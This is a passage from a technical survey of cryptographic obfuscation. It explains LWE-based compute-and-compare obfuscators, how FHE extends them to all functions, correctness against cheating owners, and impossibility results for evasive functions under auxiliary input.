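The basic scheme handles functions written as branching programs, which compute by moving through a fixed diagram. For a two-bit input, the diagram can have three columns of two dots each, with the top row labeled 0 and the bottom row labeled 1. The computation starts at the top dot of the first column and moves one column to the right at each step, reading input bit x₁ in the first step and x₂ in the second. Each dot in the first two columns has two arrows to the next column, one to follow if the bit is 0 and one if it is 1. In a permutation branching program, two arrows for the same bit value in the same step never lead to the same dot, so with two rows, each bit value either keeps the rows in place or swaps them.

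In both steps of the first program, the arrows for 0 go straight across and the arrows for 1 change rows, so the program ends in row x₁ + x₂ modulo 2. The second program has the same first step, but all arrows in its second step go straight across, so it ends in row x₁. Together the two programs compute f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ modulo 2, x₁). If the target is y = (1, 0), only the input 01 reaches it, taking the first program to the bottom row and the second to the top row.

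Programs with two rows can compute only sums modulo 2. Barrington proved in the 1980s that five rows are enough for any circuit, but a circuit of depth d, meaning that its longest chain of gates has d gates, needs up to 4^d steps. In the obfuscator, all the programs must also read the input bits in the same fixed order, which can multiply the length by the number of input bits. A circuit of depth 10 may thus need about a million steps per input bit, and one of depth 20 about a trillion. The basic scheme is therefore efficient only for circuits whose depth is logarithmic in the input size, a class called NC1.

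### Matrices that follow the path

The owner gives every dot its own matrix A, with n rows and m columns of numbers modulo q, and publishes only the matrices of the starting dots. To let users move along the arrows, the owner publishes directed encodings, which are the matrices that hid numbers in the lattice scheme for conjunctions. An encoding of a small secret matrix S along the arrow from A to A′ is a matrix C with small entries such that

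A·C ≈ S·A′,

where ≈ means equal up to small errors. The conjunction scheme had one matrix per stage. Here, a single C has to work for every row at once. If the arrows for x₁ = 1 change rows, the owner needs one C with A₀·C ≈ S·A′₁ and A₁·C ≈ S·A′₀, where the subscripts give the rows. The owner stacks A₀ and A₁ into one tall matrix and uses a trapdoor for the stack to find such a C. Each step has two encodings, one for each value of the input bit, and each uses its own random S.

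To run the program on 01, a user starts with the matrix of the first dot and multiplies it by the encoding for x₁ = 0, then by the encoding for x₂ = 1. The result is close to S*·A, where S* is the product of the two secrets and A is the matrix of the dot where the path ends. The user cannot tell which dot that is, because the result is an LWE sample and looks random to anyone who knows neither A nor S*.

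### A sum that vanishes on the target

The owner chooses the matrices in the last column so that the ones matching the target add up to zero, which makes the accepting case detectable. The two programs in the example have four such matrices, A¹₀ and A¹₁ for the top and bottom dots of the first program, and A²₀ and A²₁ for those of the second. For the target (1, 0), the owner draws A¹₀, A¹₁ and A²₁ at random and sets A²₀ = −A¹₁.

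The owner also uses the same secrets S in both programs, so both results contain the same factor S*. Adding the results gives approximately S* times the sum of two matrices, the last one from each program. On the input 01, that sum is A¹₁ + A²₀ = 0, and only the small errors remain. On any other input, the sum is a random matrix, and its product with S* has large entries.

This example uses single numbers in place of the matrices to show the arithmetic. Let q = 101, A¹₀ = 17, A¹₁ = 40, A²₀ = 61 and A²₁ = 30, so that A¹₁ + A²₀ = 0 modulo 101. Let the secrets for x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 be 2 and 5, and those for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 be 3 and 2. Each result in the table includes an error between −2 and 2.

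| Input | f(x) | S* | First program | Second program | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| 01 | (1, 0) | 4 | 61 | 41 | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 15 | 94 | 47 | 40 |
| 11 | (0, 1) | 10 | 70 | 96 | 65 |

The individual results show no pattern, but their sum is close to 0 only on the input 01. A two-bit target provides no security in practice, since anyone can try all four inputs.

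The errors grow with every multiplication. If all secret, encoding and error entries are at most β in size, a program of L steps can produce errors of about (2mβ)^L, and q must be larger still. Wichs and Zirdelis choose q above (4mβ)^L by a super-polynomial factor, which makes the chance that even one possible input passes wrongly negligible. The number of digits in q therefore grows in proportion to L. The scheme needs LWE to remain hard when the modulus is about 2^(n^δ) times larger than the errors, for a constant δ, which is a stronger assumption than LWE with a modest modulus but still a standard one. Goyal and colleagues point out that it only has to hold against polynomial-time attackers. Many proofs for more general obfuscators go through every possible input one at a time and so need exponential hardness.

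### Why the proof goes through

The security proof starts at the last column and works backwards.

1. Replace the last matrix that was chosen to make the sum zero by a random one. The original is minus the sum of the matrices that y selects, and a random choice among enough combinations gives a sum that is statistically almost indistinguishable from a random matrix, even to someone who has f and all the other matrices.
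2. The last column now consists of random matrices, so under LWE the products S·A′ plus errors in the last step look random too.
3. An encoding C that maps a matrix to a random matrix has the same distribution as a freshly drawn small matrix. Replace it by one. The arrows of the last step have now disappeared from the program.
4. Nothing uses the trapdoor for the previous column any more, so its matrices look random as well. Repeat from step 2, one column at a time, until no arrows are left.

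At the end, the program consists of random starting matrices and random small matrices, which the simulator can produce without knowing f or y.

Step 1 requires the pseudo-entropy of y to exceed n·m·log₂ q bits, the size of one whole matrix, by a super-logarithmic margin. With n = 1,000 and a 1,000-bit q, that size is more than a trillion bits.

Gentry, Gorbunov and Halevi proposed these encodings, often called GGH15, in 2015 as a general way to multiply hidden values. They suggested using them for general-purpose obfuscation and for key agreement between many people, but had no security proofs. Cryptanalysts later broke the key agreement and some other uses. The 2017 scheme uses the same matrices, but its security can be proved from LWE.

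The 2017 scheme can be proved secure under LWE, unlike the 2015 obfuscation candidate, for two reasons. First, the encoded matrices S in the 2015 candidate carried the transitions of the hidden program, so they had structure that LWE doesn't cover. In the 2017 scheme, S is only fresh randomness and the program is in the choice of arrows. Second, the known attacks on these encodings, like those on earlier multilinear maps, need results that are zero up to small errors, and in the 2017 scheme only someone who reaches the unpredictable target y obtains one. If an attacker could find an accepted input, step 1 of the proof would fail, because the sum would be visibly zero instead of random.

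The path-following matrices came from unrelated work earlier in 2017, in which Goyal, Koppula and Waters used them to build an encryption scheme that is secure in normal use but becomes insecure when it encrypts its own key. In that scheme the branching program was public, and the secret was which matrix stood for 0 and which for 1. Wichs and Zirdelis made that labelling public, so that anyone can run the program on any input, and hid the branching program instead.

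### Stretching a short target

No password or key has a trillion bits of entropy, so both papers stretch the target y with a pseudorandom generator G. The obfuscated program then tests whether G(f(x)) = G(y) instead of whether f(x) = y. G(y) is as long as the proof requires and looks uniformly random to an efficient attacker.

Adding G makes the branching programs longer, which requires a larger q, which in turn requires a longer target. This isn't circular because each output bit has its own branching program, whose length depends on the depth of G and not on how many bits G outputs. The owner can therefore fix the program length first, then q, and then make the output of G long enough.

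The generator has to be shallow, because the basic scheme handles only shallow circuits. It also has to work with seeds that are not uniformly random. Different seeds must give different outputs, or the program might accept a wrong value of f(x). Under LWE, one suitable generator multiplies the seed by a public random matrix and keeps only the leading digits of each entry of the product. The rounding replaces the random errors in LWE.

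Goyal and colleagues do not rule out that the scheme is secure without the generator, but their proof needs it. In their construction, the errors force log₂ q to be larger than the length of the ciphertext that the program reads, and that ciphertext is longer than the target y. So y has fewer than log₂ q bits and cannot supply the n·m·log₂ q bits that step 1 needs.

### From shallow functions to all functions

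Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) removes the restriction to shallow functions. It lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key and get the encrypted result.

A toy version with whole numbers shows how this can work, using the odd number 101 as the secret key. The encryption of a bit is the sum of the bit, a small even number and a random multiple of 101. For example, 510 = 5 × 101 + 4 + 1 and 306 = 3 × 101 + 2 + 1 both encrypt 1. Decryption takes the remainder modulo 101 and outputs 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. The sum of the two encryptions, 816, leaves the remainder 8, which decrypts to 0, and 1 + 1 is 0 modulo 2. Their product, 156,060, leaves the remainder 15, which decrypts to 1 = 1 × 1. Sums and products of bits are enough to build any circuit. But the amount added to the multiple of 101 grows with each multiplication, from 5 and 3 to 15 here, and decryption can fail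 once it passes 101.

Real schemes need larger numbers and ways to limit the errors. LWE is enough to build leveled schemes, where the owner must fix the maximum depth of the computation in advance. Schemes without such a limit also need a circular-security assumption, the assumption that publishing an encryption of the secret key under itself is safe.

Wichs and Zirdelis obfuscate the program for an arbitrary f and target y as follows.

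1. Generate a key pair for FHE, encrypt the code of f and publish the ciphertext.
2. Use the scheme for shallow functions to obfuscate a small program that decrypts a ciphertext and outputs 1 if the result is y.
3. To run the program on x, a user takes the encrypted code of f and computes on it to get an encryption of f(x), then gives this to the small program.

The small program contains the FHE key, but suitable FHE schemes have shallow decryption circuits, so the basic scheme can handle the program. In step 3, the user does the heavy computation on encrypted data, where depth is not a problem.

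The security argument must first remove the FHE key from the small program. Since y is unpredictable given f, and the key is independent of y, the theorem for shallow functions lets us replace the small program with a simulated one that contains no key. The security of the encryption scheme then lets us replace the encrypted code of f with encrypted zeros. The first step also covers users who run the small program on other ciphertexts, such as the results of other computations on the code of f, because it shows that the program is useless to anyone who cannot produce an encryption of y.

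The decryption circuit is the computationally heavy part to obfuscate. For a given y and λ, its size doesn't depend on the size of f, though the depth of f may affect it through the encryption scheme. If the owner describes f by a short program that runs for t steps, the obfuscated program is smaller than t. Its size grows only with log t under the circular-security assumption, or with log t and the depth of the computation under LWE alone.

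### Releasing a message

A program that outputs a hidden message when f(x) = y is more useful than one that outputs 1. The digital lockers in an earlier section did this for point functions with one extra obfuscation per message bit, and Wichs and Zirdelis use a similar method. They split the output of the generator into blocks G₀(y), G₁(y), G₂(y), …. One program tests whether G₀(f(x)) = G₀(y), which shows the user whether the input is right. For each bit i of the message, another program compares Gᵢ(f(x)) with Gᵢ(y) if the bit is 1, or with the bitwise complement of Gᵢ(y) if it is 0. On the right input, the programs that accept correspond to the 1s of the message.

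The blocks look independent, so the proof can replace the programs with simulated ones one at a time. If all the programs compared their result with y itself, the theorem would not apply, because each program would be auxiliary input about the others' target.

Goyal and colleagues also describe a way to put several bits in a single program. They make the last matrices along the target add up to a matrix with some entries of about v·√q, where v encodes the message. These entries are far larger than the errors and far smaller than a typical random number modulo q, so the user can read v off the result. The owner of a long file can instead encrypt it in the ordinary way and hide only the 128-bit key. This requires y to be unpredictable to someone who has f and the key. One possible use is a hidden message that unlocks part of a model.

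### If the owner cheats

The 2017 obfuscated programs can give wrong outputs. An honest owner can make errors negligibly likely by choosing larger parameters, but a dishonest one might look for random numbers that cause an error. Goyal, Koppula and colleagues (2020), in *On Perfect Correctness in (Lockable) Obfuscation*, give the example of a company that supplies an obfuscated program to screen video for suspicious activity. An auditor could ask for the original program and the company's random numbers, repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches. This check is worthless if the company could have started with a harmless program and chosen random numbers that make the obfuscated version flag a particular person.

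The 2017 construction can fail if the generator gives the same output for two seeds, or if the last matrices along some wrong path happen to add up to nearly zero. Goyal and colleagues prevent the first failure with a generator whose public matrix has the form [B | B·C + D], where B is random, C has small entries, and D is a fixed matrix with larger entries on its diagonal. If two seeds gave the same output on the B part, D would make their outputs differ on the other part. LWE hides the special form of the matrix.

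To solve the second problem, the construction widens the last matrices. Each has the form [A | A·S + E] if it lies on the target path and [A | A·S + E + D] if it doesn't, where S and E are small and D has very large entries. Along the target path, the A parts add up to zero and only the errors E remain. If the A parts along any other path add up to something small, the part with S is small too, but at least one copy of D remains, so the result is large and the program rejects it. No choice of random numbers can therefore make a wrong input pass. Under LWE, these matrices still look random to anyone who doesn't know y.

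The auditor still has to decide whether the original program is acceptable, which Goyal and colleagues leave open.

### A construction from encryption that fails on its own key

Kluczniak builds the same kind of obfuscator without branching programs. The construction needs an unusual FHE scheme that is secure in normal use but has a cycle tester, an algorithm that recognises ciphertexts encrypting the scheme's own secret key.

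The owner generates an FHE key k and encrypts it with an ordinary cipher, using y as the key. The owner encrypts the resulting ciphertext again with FHE and publishes it together with an FHE encryption of f. A user with input x computes an encryption of f(x) and, still working on encrypted data, uses f(x) as the key to decrypt the ordinary ciphertext. If f(x) = y, the result is an FHE encryption of k, which the cycle tester detects. Otherwise, it is almost certainly an encryption of something else.

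The proof has two main steps. The first replaces the ordinary encryption of k with an encryption of 0, and an attacker who doesn't know y cannot tell the two apart. Nothing the owner publishes then depends on k, so by the security of FHE, the second step can replace all the encrypted contents with zeros.

Hiding a message also takes less computation here. The owner publishes an FHE encryption of each message bit, and a user who has obtained an encryption of k multiplies the two ciphertexts. The result encrypts k if the bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the cycle tester reveals the bit. This takes a few operations per bit, whereas the scheme of Wichs and Zirdelis needs an obfuscated program.

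The same trick can reveal f as well as the message. Most FHE schemes encrypt single bits, so a user with an encryption of k can read the bits of k one by one and then decrypt f. Kluczniak notes that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't guarantee security against anyone who can reach y. For the constructions with GGH15 encodings, it isn't clear whether an accepted input lets a user decrypt f. But an owner who gives a customer y should assume that the customer can read the whole program.

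The tester has to recognise k in ciphertexts produced by a computation, while earlier work on cycle testers considered only fresh ones. Such a scheme can be built from compute-and-compare obfuscation. The key owner adds a random string y to the secret key of an encryption scheme, and adds to the public key an obfuscated program that releases a message when its input decrypts to y. Someone who receives an encryption of the whole secret key can then run the program on the part that contains y. Together, this construction and Kluczniak's result show that the two notions are closely linked, which explains why matrices from work on circular security are useful for obfuscation. Kluczniak's result may also lead to obfuscators from other assumptions, such as ring-LWE, but Kluczniak leaves finding them to future work. So far, the proofs that don't use general-purpose obfuscation all rest on LWE and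 GGH15 encodings.

### What it would cost

The four papers analyse asymptotic efficiency but report no running times, and nobody appears to have published an implementation of the full scheme. Srinivasan and Liu's notes for a November 2025 graduate lecture still present the 2017 construction for branching programs.

A rough calculation shows why. It uses n = 1,000, which is far too small to be secure, and a branching program with 100 steps, which is too short for most circuits of depth 4. If we ignore constant factors, the conditions of Wichs and Zirdelis require a q of about 4,500 bits and matrices with m of about 22 million. One encoding is then a square matrix with 22 million rows and takes up about a petabyte. The program needs 200 encodings for each output bit of the generator, and the generator must output about 10^14 bits. Goyal and colleagues suggest even larger parameters, with n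 above the eighth power of the program length, so a program with 1,000 steps would need n above 10^24. Their parameters are only meant to show that all the conditions can hold together.

Better engineering would reduce these figures, as it did when Cousins and colleagues implemented the 2016 conjunction scheme, but their longest patterns had only 64 positions. A decryption circuit followed by a pseudorandom generator needs a far longer chain of multiplications, which makes every matrix larger. Kluczniak mentions a 2018 extension by Chen, Vaikuntanathan and Wee to another kind of branching program that reads each input bit only once, which keeps chains short for functions that fit this form. He also says it is unclear how to base the scheme on ring-LWE so that the extra structure saves work.

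### What it yields

For conjunctions, the new result bases the 2016 scheme's guarantee on standard LWE. It also hides the fact that the program is a conjunction, since a simulated program depends only on the sizes. The fixed values need not have any entropy given the wildcard positions, as long as nobody can compute them, but this extension needs the further assumption mentioned above.

Affine tests check whether A·x = y for a secret matrix A and secret vector y. Conjunctions are the special case where A picks out certain positions of x. The theorem covers every affine test where y is unpredictable given A. Wichs and Zirdelis also use their obfuscator to make private secure sketches, which help correct errors in noisy secrets such as fingerprints.

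Another use is to publish a test for encrypted data. The key owner in any encryption scheme can obfuscate a program that decrypts a ciphertext and checks whether the result equals an unpredictable value y, then add the obfuscated program to the public key without weakening the scheme. With FHE, users can then compute on encrypted data and test whether the result is y. The target cannot be a known value such as 0, because anyone could then subtract two ciphertexts and test whether they encrypt the same value. Wichs and Zirdelis point out that a secure zero test for FHE would be essentially equivalent to a multilinear map, which nobody knows how to build from standard assumptions.

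Both papers use such tests to hide more in encrypted messages. In attribute-based encryption, a sender attaches attributes to a message, such as an email's sender, subject and date, and each key opens only messages whose attributes satisfy that key's rule. The ciphertext usually reveals the attributes to everyone. To hide them, the sender encrypts a random string y, instead of the message, under the attributes. The sender then publishes an obfuscated program that takes a key, tries to decrypt the ciphertext with it, and releases the message if the result is y. Anyone without a suitable key cannot predict y, so the program hides both the attributes and the message from them. Goyal and colleagues note that this works with keys the authority has already issued, since only the encryption step changes.

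Goyal and colleagues also use their obfuscator to find more gaps between the random oracle model and actual hash functions. The Fujisaki-Okamoto transformation, a standard way to strengthen an encryption scheme with a hash function, is provably secure with a random oracle. They build an encryption scheme, contrived like the earlier counterexamples, for which the transformation lets anyone recover the message when it uses any actual hash function up to a size fixed in advance.

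The last application obfuscates circuits that never output 1. It uses witness encryption, which encrypts a message so that only someone with a solution to a given puzzle can read it, and nobody can if the puzzle has no solution. To obfuscate a circuit C, the owner encrypts a random y under the puzzle "find an x with C(x) = 1", then obfuscates a program that tries to decrypt the ciphertext using its input x as the solution and compares the result with y. The obfuscated program computes the same function as C. If C never outputs 1, the puzzle has no solution and y stays hidden, so no efficient attacker can distinguish the obfuscated program from that of another circuit of the same size that never outputs 1.

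Wichs and Zirdelis call this null iO. It applies to every circuit, but the security guarantee covers only circuits that reject all inputs. The guarantee does not cover a password check, because it accepts one string. General-purpose iO implies null iO, and null iO implies witness encryption. The new construction shows that, under LWE, witness encryption also implies null iO. Wichs and Zirdelis left open whether null iO is enough to build iO for all circuits.

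## Larger classes: all evasive functions, and functions with random-looking outputs

The classes in the last four sections are evasive when their secrets are hard to guess, so one might ask whether a single obfuscator could handle every evasive class. In 2014, Barak, Bitansky and colleagues found an obfuscator for a much larger family than hyperplane tests, but they also found evasive programs that no obfuscator can protect.

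Their work uses distributional VBB security and input hiding, the guarantee that nobody can find an accepted input. Neither implies the other in general, but VBB does imply input hiding if each program in the class accepts only polynomially many inputs. Suppose each program accepts 10 inputs and an attacker finds one of them 5% of the time. Then the attacker finds the entry at some fixed position in the sorted list of accepted inputs, say the fourth, at least 0.5% of the time. The parity of a random selection of that entry's bits is a yes-or-no fact about the program. The attacker predicts it correctly whenever it finds the entry and half of the time otherwise, so it beats chance, which VBB rules out. This argument doesn't work for hyperplanes because they accept far too many inputs.

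### Zero sets of polynomials

A hyperplane test checks whether a linear expression is 0 modulo a large prime p. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues replace the linear expression with a low-degree polynomial U(k, x), where k is a list of secret numbers and x is the input. For example, a program could accept the point (x₁, x₂) if (x₁ − k₁)² + (x₂ − k₂)² − k₃ is 0 modulo p, which describes a circle with a secret centre and radius. If k = (3, 5, 25), the program accepts (7, 8), because 16 + 9 = 25. Any fixed input passes either for every k or for at most a fraction d/p of them, where d is the degree. The class is therefore evasive if we set aside the inputs that always pass, which anyone can recognise.

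Testing the circle equation requires multiplying secret numbers, which an ordinary group does not allow. The obfuscator instead uses graded encodings, a form of the multilinear maps from the section on conjunctions. Anyone can encode a number at level 1, add encodings of the same level, and multiply two encodings, which multiplies the numbers inside and adds the levels. Anyone can also test whether an encoding at a fixed top level contains 0.

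The input-hiding version publishes a level-1 encoding of each secret. For the circle, a user encodes x₁ and x₂, subtracts the encoded centre, squares the two differences and adds the squares to get a level-2 encoding. The user then multiplies the encoding of k₃ by an encoding of 1 to raise it to level 2, subtracts it from the sum and tests whether the result encodes 0.

The proof assumes only that nobody can recover a random number r from its level-1 encoding, which is the counterpart of the discrete logarithm assumption. If an attacker could find accepted inputs, someone could recover r by putting its encoding in the place of k₃, choosing k₁ and k₂ at random, and giving the program to the attacker. Any accepted point (x₁, x₂) then gives r = (x₁ − k₁)² + (x₂ − k₂)². For other polynomials, the accepted input gives an equation in one unknown with at most d solutions, so choosing one at random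 is correct with probability at least 1/d.

The unknown may also drop out of the equation, as k₁ does from k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ = 0 when x₁ = 0. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues show how to split U into simpler polynomials so that at least one of the ℓ secrets always stays in its equation. Putting r in a random position then recovers r with probability at least ε/(ℓd), where ε is the attacker's success probability. With three secrets, degree 2 and ε = 10%, this bound is about 1.7%.

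Hiding every yes-or-no fact about k requires a more elaborate version, which publishes encodings of r and rk for each secret k, with a fresh random r, much like Canetti's pair (r, r^x). Users treat each pair as the fraction rk/r, so adding two pairs requires a common denominator. Each layer of gates can double the level of the encodings, so the polynomial must have a formula of logarithmic depth. The proof assumes that a pair hides every yes-or-no fact about a random k. This is close to assuming the conclusion, though the assumption covers only one secret rather than the whole program.

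Both versions need multilinear maps that satisfy these assumptions. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues noted that the first candidate maps did not, and knew of no attack on the next candidate. In 2015, Cheon and colleagues published severe attacks that start from encodings of 0. Badrinarayanan, Miles and colleagues (2015) responded in *Post-Zeroizing Obfuscation* with an obfuscator for evasive functions that resisted all attacks known at the time. They proved that an attacker who uses only the permitted operations can never create a top-level encoding of 0. According to the paper, the assumptions behind some earlier obfuscators no longer had any plausible instantiation. The polynomial obfuscator seems to be one of these, with a valid proof but no maps that satisfy its assumptions.

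Galbraith and Li avoid multilinear maps and large primes, but prove only input hiding. An algebraic set is the set of common solutions of several equations. Modulo 2, one linear equation accepts half of all inputs, while 128 independent ones together accept a 2^-128 fraction. For fields of polynomial size, Galbraith and Li also handle projective sets, where all non-zero multiples of a vector count as the same point. The projective construction assumes an input-hiding obfuscator for small-superset tests, which accept any set that contains a hidden set and does not exceed a fixed size.

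### Evasive programs that no obfuscator can protect

The 2001 impossibility proof uses programs that take their own code as input. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues adapt it to evasive functions, using two programs that share random n-bit secrets α and β.

- The locker returns β on the input α, and only 0s on any other input.
- The tester takes a program P as its input, runs P on α for a limited time, and outputs the first bit of β if P returns β. Otherwise it outputs 0.

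The locker and the tester are both evasive, because nobody can guess α or write a program that returns β without knowing β. The machine M combines them, with a switch that selects which one runs. An attacker who has any obfuscated version of M can set the switch to "locker" to get a working copy of the locker, then give that copy to the tester. The tester always returns the first bit of β. A simulator that can only query M gets only 0s, so it guesses the bit correctly half of the time. When the bit is 1, the attacker has also found an accepted input, so the obfuscation does not hide M's accepted inputs either. The attack requires only that the obfuscated program still works.

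But M has to read an input longer than its own obfuscated code. A Turing machine can do this because it accepts inputs of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of input wires. For circuits, Barak, Bitansky and colleagues therefore rule out only worst-case VBB, which must hold for every program in the class. They use the circuits C_s from the 2001 proof, whose secret s can be extracted from working code but not from queries. Their program runs C_s if part of its input equals a second secret α, and outputs 0 otherwise. It is evasive for random α, but worst-case security also has to hold when α is 000…0. An attacker who tries that value obtains working code for C_s and extracts s. Even if α is random, the same attack works for anyone whose auxiliary input contains α.

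An LWE-based obfuscator can protect the locker and the tester separately, because both can be written as compute-and-compare programs with unpredictable targets. The theorem no longer applies when the owner publishes both programs. It requires the tester's target β to be unpredictable even to someone who knows α and has the locker, and that person can get β by running the locker on α.

### Side information that works as a lock

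The tester accepts any working copy of the locker. Goldwasser and Kalai had already used a tester of this kind in 2005, as auxiliary input in a proof against obfuscating functions that are not evasive.

A class of functions has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy if, for every polynomial p, there is a list of polynomially many inputs on which the outputs appear to have at least p(n) bits of min-entropy, even to someone who can query the function everywhere else. Pseudorandom functions have this property, as do encryption and randomised signature algorithms that take their random choices from a pseudorandom function. If the outputs really had that much min-entropy, a short program could almost never reproduce them, since there are only 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits and at least 2^2000 possible lists with 2,000 bits of min-entropy. But the obfuscated code is a short program that gives the right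 outputs on the list.

The lock contains a secret bit b and releases it to anyone who supplies a short program with the right outputs on the list. An attacker with the obfuscated code can open the lock, but a simulator with only queries cannot write a suitable program. This argument requires that the lock hide b from anyone who cannot open it. Goldwasser and Kalai call such locks point-filter functions and prove that if they can be obfuscated against dependent auxiliary input, then no class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be. They also show that these locks can be obfuscated if some NP-complete problem has a hard-core predicate, a bit that is easy to compute from a solution and hard to compute without one.

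Witness encryption, described in the previous section, gives a more direct way to build the lock. The proof can replace the listed outputs with values of high min-entropy without any efficient attacker noticing. After this change, almost certainly no short program fits the list, so the puzzle has no solution and the encryption hides b.

Auxiliary input can also make obfuscation impossible when it is independent of the hidden program. Goldwasser and Kalai study filter functions, which return C(x) only to users who supply a solution to the puzzle x. For example, a certification authority might sign a user's identity (N, y) only for someone who knows a square root of y modulo N. If the puzzles come from an NP-complete problem and C is, for instance, a pseudorandom function, the filter functions have no obfuscator that is secure against independent auxiliary input.

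The proof starts by assuming that such an obfuscator exists. The auxiliary input is then an obfuscated filter function for an unrelated random function K. Roughly, one possible puzzle is to find a short program that agrees with the filtered C on a given list of inputs. The obfuscated code of the filtered C solves this puzzle, so an attacker can use it to get K's value at that puzzle. A simulator has no solution and cannot predict the value. The theorem needs no unproven assumption.

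Point functions are an exception. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any obfuscator for point functions that is secure without auxiliary input is also secure with independent auxiliary input. Canetti had suggested signing an obfuscated point function for a message instead of the message itself, so that only people who already know the message can check the signature. The theorem shows that this scheme remains secure for many messages if the signer draws them independently and uniformly at random.

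Digital lockers, which return a hidden message m on the secret input x, are more fragile. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation versus Multi-Bit Point Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Brzuska and Mittelbach, 2014) proves that if iO exists, no locker can be secure against every auxiliary input that keeps x hard to find. The auxiliary input used in the proof is a tester that contains x and G(m), where G is a pseudorandom generator. The tester takes a program P and outputs 1 if G(P(x)) = G(m), so anyone who has both the locker and the tester can confirm that they match.

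The tester reveals nothing about x by itself. G(m) is computationally indistinguishable from a random string, and a random string is almost certainly not an output of G, so a tester that used one in place of G(m) would reject every input. Under iO, that tester's code is indistinguishable from that of a program that always outputs 0. The compute-and-compare obfuscator can replace iO here, so LWE is enough to prove the same conflict. Ordinary point functions avoid the conflict because their only message, 1, is predictable, so a tester for them would accept any program that always outputs 1.

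Nobody is likely to publish such a tester by accident, and an owner can avoid the attack by using each secret in only one program. Owners who reuse a key in several programs, as Alice does with her two mail filters in the first section, have to show that none of those programs works as a tester for another.

### What queries must already reveal

The attacks above need special programs or side information. A more general limit applies if the simulator must produce a whole fake program instead of one bit. *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes* (Hofheinz, Malone-Lee and Stam, 2009) defines security using a distinguisher that can query a function f drawn at random. The distinguisher receives either a real obfuscation of f or a fake that the simulator made using only queries to f. The obfuscator is secure if no efficient distinguisher can tell the two apart.

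One possible distinguisher runs the program it received on random inputs and compares the results with f. A real obfuscation always agrees with f, so the simulator's fake must agree on almost all inputs. The simulator built that fake using only queries to f, so it has learned a close approximation of f. Any class of deterministic functions that can be obfuscated under this definition must therefore be approximately learnable from queries. Hada had observed a connection with learning, and this result is the average-case counterpart of Wee's theorem on exact learning.

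Hofheinz and colleagues state the approximate version as a general remark and write out the proof for pseudorandom functions. The distinguisher picks a random input x and checks the program's output there. The simulator almost certainly never queried f at x, and a pseudorandom function's other outputs do not help predict f(x), so the simulated program gives a wrong answer. The same reasoning rules out obfuscating deterministic signature schemes and the decryption algorithms of public-key encryption.

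Evasive classes pass this test with no queries, because the program that always outputs 0 agrees with a randomly drawn member of the class except on inputs that nobody can find. Hofheinz and colleagues also give a simple obfuscator for uniformly random point functions. If f outputs 1 only at x, the obfuscator publishes Π(x) for a one-way permutation Π. Their simulator publishes Π(x′) for a random x′. A distinguisher can tell the two apart only by querying f at x, and finding x requires inverting Π.

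This scheme satisfies the definition, although Π(x) may expose the first bit of x, which the one-bit VBB definition forbids. Hofheinz and colleagues also propose a stronger definition that gives the distinguisher the full description of f. The scheme does not meet this definition, because a distinguisher that knows x can compute Π(x) itself. Hofheinz and colleagues could satisfy the stronger definition only with toy examples.

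Which functions are worth trying to obfuscate therefore depends on the definition. The one-bit definition does not rule out protecting functions that nobody can approximate from queries, although Barak, Goldreich and colleagues showed that some contrived pseudorandom functions have no obfuscator even under this definition. Under the simulation-based definition, a deterministic function with varied outputs, such as a classifier, can be obfuscated only if users could already copy it approximately.

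This limit does not apply to randomised functions, because they have no single correct output to compare with. Hofheinz and colleagues show that obfuscating the encryption algorithm of a private-key scheme gives a secure public-key scheme, and that some private-key schemes can be obfuscated this way. But their example is really a public-key scheme presented as a private-key one, so it shows only that the definition can be met.

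### Splitting any program into a learnable part and an evasive part

Approximate learning also explains why obfuscating all evasive functions is hard. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues show that an obfuscator for all evasive circuits would nearly give one for all circuits under VGB security, which allows the simulator unlimited computing time but few queries. The owner of a program C from any class proceeds as follows.

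1. Start with the whole class as candidates. Repeatedly query C on the input that splits the candidates most evenly, and discard those that disagree with the answer.
2. Stop when, on every input, nearly all remaining candidates give the same output.
3. Draw n of the remaining candidates at random and publish their majority vote, V, in plain form.
4. Obfuscate the program D that outputs 1 on exactly those inputs where V and C differ.

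A user computes C by running V and flipping its output whenever D outputs 1. Publishing V doesn't violate VGB security, because anyone with enough computing time could construct V from queries alone. D outputs 1 only where V and C disagree, and those inputs are rare and hard to find, so D belongs to an evasive class and the evasive obfuscator can be applied to it.

The majority vote is necessary. If C is a point function for x, a single random candidate would be a point function for some other x′, so D would accept both x and x′, and anyone could read x′ from the published candidate. A majority of many random point functions outputs 0 everywhere, so it reveals no accepted input.

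The simulator in this result makes slightly more than polynomially many queries, and the owner may need unlimited computing time, although iO would remove that requirement. An obfuscator for all evasive circuits would be this powerful, so researchers have little reason to expect one from the simple tools that work for point functions and hyperplanes.

### Functions whose outputs look random

Pseudorandom functions are at the opposite extreme from evasive ones, since every output looks like coin flips. *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications*, by Branco, Döttling and colleagues, defines a way to protect them that does not conflict with the limit on approximate learning. If the entire table of outputs of a function f_K with a random key K looks random, even to an attacker with enough time to read the whole table and any auxiliary input, then the obfuscated code for f_K must look the same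 as the obfuscated code for an independent key K′. In the strongest version, the obfuscated code looks like a string of random bits.

A program made of random bits does not compute f_K, but its outputs look as random as the real ones. The attacker can't tell the difference only because it has no true outputs of f_K to compare with, whereas the distinguisher of Hofheinz and colleagues can query f. If someone publishes even one 128-bit output of f_K elsewhere, the table no longer looks random given that auxiliary input, and the guarantee no longer holds. Functions with visible patterns in their outputs, including trained classifiers, never meet the condition that the table look random.

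The construction first produces an obfuscated program slightly smaller than the full table of outputs. The owner publishes K encrypted with FHE, and a user computes on the ciphertext to get encryptions of every output. The owner also publishes a short hint that decrypts all the outputs at once but not K. If the table has k³ numbers, the hint and its supporting matrix have only about k², ignoring logarithmic factors. With k = 1,000, that is about a million numbers instead of a billion.

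Further steps move the remaining work from the owner to the user and apply the method repeatedly until the program is small. Earlier lattice-based obfuscators used similar hints but relied on new assumptions to mask them safely, and attacks showed that some of these were false. Branco and colleagues rely on LWE and an assumption called evasive LWE.

### Evasive LWE and its counterexamples

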